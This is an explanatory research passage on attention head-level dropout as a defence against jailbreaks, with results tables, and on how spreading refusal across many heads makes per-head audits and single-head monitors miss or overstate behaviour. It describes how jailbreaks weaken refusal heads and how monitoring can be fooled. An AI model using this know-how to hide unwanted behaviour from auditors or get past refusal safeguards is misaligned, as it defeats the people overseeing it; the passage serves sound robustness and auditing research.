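Huang and colleagues think a model is vulnerable when its refusals depend on a small number of attention heads. They found that successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) weakened the contribution of the heads that normally matter most for refusal. They therefore developed attention head-level dropout, which trains a model to refuse even when many of its heads are missing.

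During training on harmful requests, the method switches off each head in every layer with a probability of one half. It doubles the output of the remaining heads to keep the average total the same. The model cannot rely on any particular head, so the loss favours refusals that many different sets of heads can produce. The training data includes 256 harmful requests, with the model's own responses as targets. It also includes ordinary requests, to preserve the model's other abilities. All heads stay active for the ordinary requests and at test time.

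The table gives the range of harmful answers under four automated jailbreak attacks.

| Model | Original | After head-level dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38–100% | 0–0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74–100% | 0–1.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 81–100% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 75–100% | 0.7–21% |

Harmful answers also increased much more slowly when the researchers removed heads from the retrained models. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 2.5 points. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose by only 2 points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models.

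The result fits the idea that dropout encourages backups, but some of the improvement may come from the extra training on harmful requests, which the original models in the main comparison did not receive. Fine-tuning the same models on the same data with all heads active would separate the two effects.

If the method works as intended, it may make refusal harder to audit. Suppose refusal requires a total signal of 4, and each head's output along the relevant direction varies by about 0.5 from request to request for reasons unrelated to refusal. If four heads supply 1 each, each contribution is twice the noise, and removing a head takes away a quarter of the signal. If forty heads supply 0.1 each, each contribution is a fifth of the noise, and removing a head takes away 2.5% of the signal. An auditor who tests heads one at a time could find the first group easily and miss the second.

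The total is the same in both cases, so an auditor could still look for it in the residual stream, where the heads' outputs add up. The trade-off is therefore mainly between robustness and ease of auditing individual heads. Huang and colleagues tested robustness but not ease of auditing, so how much harder these audits would be in practice is an open question. An unwanted behaviour learned under similar conditions would presumably be just as hard to trace to particular heads.

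### What an auditor may claim

Each test supports a different claim, and every claim is limited to the kinds of prompts in the test.

| Result | What an auditor may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A head attends to relevant tokens or writes towards the behaviour | The head is active when the behaviour occurs | Whether the model needs it |
| Removing a head weakens the behaviour more than removing similar random heads | The model relies on the head | Which other heads contribute, and what else the head does |
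| Removing a head changes nothing | The rest of the model can manage without the head | Whether the intact model uses it |
| Removing a group ends the behaviour, and general ability survives | The model needs something in the group | Whether every head in the group matters |
| A group produces the behaviour alone | The group is sufficient | Whether the full model has other routes |
| Conditional co-ablation finds no further heads | The search found no backup for the primary heads it started from | Backups for other heads, or in MLP layers |
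| A monitor on a head detects the behaviour | The head carries a usable signal | How often the behaviour occurs without that signal |

The second claim requires careful controls. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) has a suitable design for testing whether heads that promote the answer letters in multiple-choice questions also affect refusal. It selects heads on one set of questions, removes them on another using both zero and mean ablation, and compares the results with those for random heads from the same layers. It also measures the effects on letters and refusals separately, to help show whether a head affects one or both.

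Ablating a single head can produce a null result in two situations. In the first, the model shows the behaviour both before and after the ablation. For example, a model might give sycophantic answers to 30% of questions with or without a certain head. This result means only that the head is not essential to the behaviour, perhaps because other heads compensated.

In the second situation, the test prompts never trigger the behaviour, so ablating a head has nothing to remove. If none of 50 prompts produces a harmful answer, the true rate on similar prompts could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence), and it could be much higher on other kinds of prompts.

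Monitoring one head has a similar weakness. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of the cases in which a behaviour depends on head A, but in 40% of all cases the model uses other heads instead. The monitor then detects only 54% of cases overall. An auditor who tested the monitor only on prompts that involve head A would measure a detection rate of 90%.

Huang and colleagues found that different jailbreaks weakened different heads. One kind of jailbreak increased the refusal-related output of a particular head while the total for the eight most important heads fell. Monitoring that head alone would have made the safeguard seem stronger than usual when the total refusal signal had weakened.
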